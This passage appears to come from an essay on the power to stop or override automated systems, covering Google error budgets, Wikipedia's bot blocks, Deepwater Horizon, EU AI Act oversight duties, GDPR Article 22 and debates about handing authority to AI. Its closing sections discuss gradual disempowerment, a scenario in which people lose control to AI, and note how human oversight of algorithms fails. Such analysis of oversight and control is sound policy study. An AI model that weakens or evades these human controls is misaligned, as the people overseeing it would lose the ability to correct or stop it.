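Suppose a service fails for 25 minutes on day 3 and 20 minutes on day 12. Its downtime now totals 45 minutes, so the team stops releasing changes. If the company always counts the previous 30 days, the first failure drops out of the total around day 33. That leaves 20 minutes, and releases can resume after a freeze of about three weeks.

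Google usually counts failed requests rather than minutes of downtime, so an outage at a quiet hour uses less of the error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out rules for an imaginary game service. With a million requests in four weeks and a 99.9% target, 1,000 requests may fail. If more than that fail, the team halts all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and fix the cause.

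The freeze leaves the service running but stops people from changing it. This is sensible because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages. The burden falls mostly on developers and on users who have to wait for new features. Google Cloud (2018) also warns that if developers keep writing code during a long freeze, the unreleased changes will pile up and almost certainly cause a series of broken releases later.

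The budget makes it easier for an engineer to refuse developers' next release, because the engineer only has to show that the service has failed too often, not persuade them that it is dangerous to release. Tyler Capital's rule of stopping when it could no longer see what its trading system was doing had the same advantage.

The rule can be slow, however. In a scenario Google Cloud describes, reliability engineers call in the developers after about a week of errors. The developers' repairs reach users on day 16 but don't work, and by then it is impractical to undo two weeks of daily releases. Releases stop only when the budget runs out on day 20.

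The power to stop also depends on managers. In Thurgood's policy, disputes go to the chief technology officer, who could side with the developers every time. *SLO Adoption and Usage in SRE*, as quoted in a reader's notes, says that error budgets align the two sides "only if all teams and leadership support an error budget culture". Mustin, in *Notes on Service Level Objectives*, informally surveyed people who worked with these objectives and found that product teams often ignored them. Some objectives survived only as automatic messages in a chat channel. The survey can't show how common this is, and there is little public evidence on how often companies freeze releases.

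### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia depends on bots, programs that edit its articles automatically, for jobs such as undoing vandalism and repairing links. Almost everyone involved is a volunteer, so nobody can rely on a manager to control the bots. The English-language site's bot policy requires approval before a bot runs and lets people other than its operator stop it.

An operator first describes the proposed task on a public page, where anyone can comment. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, may then allow a short trial, often of about 50 edits, and examine the results before approving the bot. The operator must answer questions and complaints promptly and politely for as long as the bot runs.

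If a bot malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task, any administrator (a volunteer with extra technical powers) can block its account without the operator's consent or any understanding of the code. The policy also encourages operators to let ordinary editors stop a bot, for example by leaving a message on its discussion page.

Bots doing non-urgent work should edit only about once every ten seconds. If an administrator takes 20 minutes to notice a fault, the bot will have made about 120 bad edits, which people can find in the pages' histories and undo. Knight Capital had no such way to undo its router's trades.

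A dispute over SmackBot exposed a weakness in these rules. The bot did small maintenance jobs, such as adding dates to the notices that mark articles needing work. Other editors complained that it also made trivial formatting changes without approval, and administrators repeatedly blocked it. Each block stopped the bot, but its operator was also an administrator and could lift it. In 2012, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that settles disputes, found that the operator had unblocked the bot many times without first resolving the problem behind the block. The committee banned the operator from automated editing and removed their administrator powers.

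Stopping a useful bot burdens other volunteers and readers. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), Geiger and Halfaker studied four periods in 2011 when ClueBot NG, a bot that removes vandalism, was not running. Bad edits stayed up almost twice as long, but people and other programs eventually removed them. Wikipedia can risk blocking a bot on suspicion partly because others can take over its work.

### Deepwater Horizon

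On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had hired the rig and its drilling crew from Transocean. Everyone on board had stop-work authority, permission to halt any job they considered unsafe.

*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the commission that President Obama appointed to investigate, describes several chances to use it. That evening, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They released the pressure in the well, which should then have stayed at zero, but in the drill pipe it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. According to survivors, one of the crew attributed this to a "bladder effect" from heavy fluid higher up, an explanation that experts later rejected. A BP supervisor asked for another test, using a different pipe. Nothing flowed from that pipe, and the men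 accepted the test as a success even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400.

They then began replacing the heavy mud in the well with seawater, which removed much of the weight holding the oil and gas down. From about nine o'clock, the pressure rose when it should have been falling. At about half past nine, the crew stopped the pumps to look into another odd reading, but they didn't close the well. Like Knight's staff, they looked for the cause while the danger grew. About ten minutes later, mud poured onto the rig floor. They then tried to close the well, but the gas exploded within minutes.

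A separate investigation by the Coast Guard and the offshore drilling regulator listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause. The commission's findings help explain that failure. Neither the industry nor the government had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the pressure test, and BP had no effective rule requiring the people on the rig to call experts on shore about a confusing result.

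Fear and money may have contributed. A few weeks earlier, 46% of the crew members surveyed thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The rig cost BP about $1 million a day, and the well was about six weeks late and $58 million over budget. But the commission's chief counsel said he had found no case of someone on the rig knowingly choosing money over safety. Fear also doesn't explain the pressure test very well, since people openly questioned the reading but accepted a bad answer.

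When nobody can explain a problem on Toyota's line, the unresolved call stops production, so the person who wants to continue has to act. The rig differed mainly in that work continued unless somebody was sure enough of the danger to halt it in front of supervisors who had accepted an innocent explanation. Google's engineers don't need that certainty either, because they can point to a number. A Wikipedia administrator needs some evidence of a fault, but a mistaken block does little harm and is easy to reverse.

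Toyota's workers also use their authority all the time, mostly for small problems. People who may stop work only in an emergency get little practice at it, and they first have to recognise the emergency. Since 2013, US offshore rules have required companies to let workers stop work without fear of reprisal. The requirement covers cases of imminent risk or danger, and the men who accepted the pressure test did not think they were facing either.

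### When the system acts in milliseconds

Toyota's procedure works because a team leader can reach the station before the job is finished. At Knight's average rate, a one-minute grace period would have allowed another 90,000 trades. A system that fast has to stop before help arrives.

Toyota has a much older version of this. In 1896 its founder's father, Sakichi Toyoda, developed a power loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke. Toyota calls the principle jidoka, or "automation with a human touch". A machine that detects a fault stops and lights the andon board, so nobody has to watch it. People still decide which faults should stop the machine and when it may restart. The weakness is that some faults are hard for a machine to detect. A trading program, for example, can't easily tell that a rumour is false.

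An error budget can work at any speed if software counts the errors and enforces the limit. Claude Code's auto mode does something similar when it brings back approval prompts after three blocked commands in a row. But an error budget allows some damage before it stops anything, so it has to be small if each error is serious.

Wikipedia's approvals and trials can also be used elsewhere, since they take place before the bot starts work. Its speed limit suits any job that isn't urgent, including many that AI agents do, but would defeat the purpose of high-frequency trading. Control by an outsider is more widely useful. An exchange that can cancel a firm's orders doesn't need to reach anybody at the firm, and the firm can't reverse the cancellation the way SmackBot's operator reversed the blocks.

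An automatic stop doesn't depend on a worker's willingness to pull a cord, but someone has to set the limit that triggers it, and that person will hear complaints after every false alarm. The easiest response is to loosen the limit, as Citigroup's staff did in 2020 when volatile prices kept suspending trades. An engineer who keeps a limit tight needs the same reassurance about blame that Cho gave the workers at Georgetown.

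## Laws that require a human able to override

Toyota and Google let their staff stop work because both companies thought it was good for business. The European Union has begun to make a similar power compulsory. Its AI Act of 2024 will require certain AI systems to let people oversee and overrule them, and its older data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts fully automated decisions about people.

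### Article 14 of the AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, grading students, judging creditworthiness and helping courts. Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. Trading algorithms, content moderation and coding agents are generally on neither list, though other rules apply to trading firms and platforms.

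Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the system must enable these people to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Clause | What the person must be able to do |
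|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar |

Clause (a) doesn't require anyone to explain each decision. A bank's staff may not know why a neural network rejected a particular applicant, but the provider could still warn them that the network is often wrong about people who have recently moved to the country.

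Clause (b) is the weakest, because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. In Skitka's experiment, explaining the bias to people beforehand reduced only one of the two kinds of error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, questions whether the Act should require awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk directly.

It is also hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular mistake, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers can measure the bias by having the same people work with and without AI, but employers rarely have that comparison. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes one such study, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI.

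Clause (c) matters because people easily misread scores. A recruiter who sees a score of 70 needs to know whether it means the applicant has a 70% chance of doing well or ranks above 70% of other applicants.

Clause (d) of Article 14 contains the power to override. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* interprets the article as requiring a human who can override the system, not just one who is present. That seems right, but the article is mostly about how to build the system, and an operator can have a working override button but no time to press it.

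Clause (e) requires the system to halt in a safe state, so a kill switch alone is not enough. Cutting the power to a surgical robot in the middle of an operation would stop it but might well injure the patient.

The Act adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirmed 30% of false matches (an invented figure) and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 9%. But two people comparing the same similar faces will often make the same mistake, so the real figure would probably be between 9% and 30%. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities on the grounds that the rule would be disproportionate,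 and those authorities are likely to be among the main users.

### What the deployer must do, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may be dangerous, it must suspend the system and notify the provider and the regulator.

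Together, the two articles do a fair amount to help a person notice and judge a problem, but less to ensure that the person has time to act. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff, so an employer could give one well-trained reviewer 500 cases a day. The articles also don't expressly protect a reviewer from punishment. A court might decide that someone who risks dismissal for overriding lacks the "necessary" authority, but reviewers can't rely on that yet.

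Neither article applies yet. The original start date for Annex III uses was 2 August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the deadline. The EU's stated reason was that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

| Systems | When the duties apply |
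|---|---|
| Annex III uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in their design |

The exemption for older systems could matter for years, because it covers a type and model, not just the copies already in use. If a provider launches a hiring system in November 2027, a company could buy a new copy in 2029 without taking on the duties in Article 26, as long as the design stayed the same. But AI products change often, so many will probably lose the exemption quickly.

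Regulators will also need a way to test compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that methods will range from checklists to experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist takes little effort, but Citigroup's pop-up, with its "Cancel all" button, would have passed one that required only that the trader be able to stop the order. Experimenters could plant wrong outputs, much as airports plant fake weapons to test screeners, but running such an experiment well takes considerable expertise.

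### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

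As in the Digital Services Act, the word "solely" leaves a loophole for reviewers who approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's data protection authorities therefore advised in 2018 that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Britain's regulator added in 2020 that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a human has rubber-stamped it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found no precise definition of "meaningful" in such policies, but they broadly agree on what a reviewer needs:

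- the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm
- an understanding of how it works
- the habit of weighing all the relevant information, without depending on the algorithm's recommendation.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, uses a more demanding definition. In its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), oversight is meaningful only if it improves the quality of the decisions, though the document doesn't offer legal interpretation. One of its examples is the algorithm that Britain's exam regulator used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

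The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a lender then turned down. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA disclosed only the outline of its method and argued that the lender had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the lender would be unable to.

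A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 simply by putting a person at the end of the process, but the ruling leaves open how strong the reliance has to be. Some regulators treat frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. As with approval prompts, though, a careful reviewer may also agree nearly every time, and such a test could push reviewers to overturn good decisions for the sake of appearances. Checking what else the reviewer looks at, and what they do when the score is wrong, would be more informative.

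### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policy documents with such rules. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for meaningful human input. He argues that all of them falsely assume people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong.

In his examples, people trust algorithms both too much and too little. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrule an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which has raised detention rates. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and a colleague in which seeing a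 risk score did not make people's pretrial decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

If oversight doesn't work, a law that requires it may do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). In that case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

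Such rules can also shift blame from the people who chose the system to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators deserved some blame, but so did the people who bought such an inaccurate system. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the law helps create it.

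Green would instead make a government agency justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first have to show that an algorithm is acceptable for the decision at all. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would consider how reliable the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances. If it wanted staff to oversee the algorithm, it would have to test whether people can do this, first in experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners. Finally, it would publish its reasons and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council approves it.

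Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make decisions that follow clear rules, with little or no human supervision.

### A test with hiring and lending staff

Researchers at the European Commission have tested whether oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a small job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well on the sums or repaid a lot of the loan.

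About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both.

The experiment formally met much of Article 14. The researchers warned participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, showed them how each characteristic affected its rating, and left them free to reject its advice. But these measures did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

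According to an abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals in their study followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. A coin toss would have matched the advice about half the time, so they were hardly obeying it blindly. A biased system can evidently influence the results even when people reject much of its advice.

The experiment was an online game played for a few euros. The generic AI was more accurate in the researchers' tests (about 91% against 85%), so participants had a financial reason to follow its advice. Real employers often have a similar reason. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight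 is not enough, and also calls for better systems, training and continuous monitoring. This supports Green's view that institutions should take on more of the oversight.

### How far Green's argument goes

But human overrides sometimes improve decisions. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of a risk tool's errors. The car parts merchants described earlier also improved on their software's decisions about newer products.

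The EDPS accepts much of the same evidence but tries to repair oversight instead of moving away from it. It recommends that systems detect cases they can't handle and pass them to a person in time. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants the organisation to treat and supervise the system as if it were deciding alone. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that people's ability to catch the system's mistakes also depends on which cases they see, though the study did not test the reviewers.

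Prior approval has problems too. Council members may understand an algorithm no better than the staff who use it, and nobody can foresee every unusual case. Some families' circumstances won't fit any of an approved welfare system's categories, and someone has to be able to help them. Green doesn't propose removing that person. He mainly wants the agency to prove that oversight works before relying on it, which seems fair when a decision affects someone's liberty or income.

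### Should people keep the final say?

Even a reviewer with time, skill and a supportive employer may be worse than the machine. In an invented example, an AI system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 diagnoses. A doctor who reviews the diagnoses corrects five of the mistakes but overturns 20 correct diagnoses, which raises the number of mistakes to 25. On the accuracy argument, it would be wrong to insist on the doctor's veto, because 15 more patients would be misdiagnosed.

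This argument is strong when everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. A patient either has the disease or doesn't, but there is no similar test for how much a city should spend on schools. People also accept some decisions because of who makes them. Voters can remove a government that raises their taxes, even if its economists were right. And if a decision does harm, somebody should be answerable for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises one account of human control, which requires that people can trace a system's behaviour to someone who understood it and could influence it. A reviewer with no real choice doesn't meet that standard, so keeping a human in the process doesn't by itself make anyone accountable.

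In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that many sensible handovers to AI could add up to people losing control of their societies, without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles, institutions have less reason to look after people. Competition makes handovers hard to resist, because a company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. Losing control in one area can also lead to losing it in another, for example if companies that hardly need employees use their wealth to influence governments.

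*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. The objection is fair, because people who saw their jobs and influence disappearing might use their remaining power to slow AI down. But they would have to recognise the problem and act together before they lost that power.

The threat of gradual disempowerment is a much better reason for people to keep the power to choose which decisions machines make, and to take decisions back, than to keep the doctor's veto over every scan, which it supports only weakly. A hospital can let software read scans without a veto and still take that work back later, as long as it has enough doctors who can read scans themselves.

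AI company leaders argued publicly in November 2026 about whether people should hand authority to AI. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had said in February that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, though he has also said that people should keep control of many other decisions, even if they make them less well than AI would. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, which responded that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

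Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable to let it drive a car or design a drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. All three companies compete for customers and public approval, so these statements are better evidence of what their leaders want to be seen to support than of how much control their products leave to people.

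Amodei's distinction is useful, but many decisions fit both of its categories. Approving one loan or one more week in a nursing home is a specific task. A system that does this for millions of people is also setting policy that most of them never voted on.
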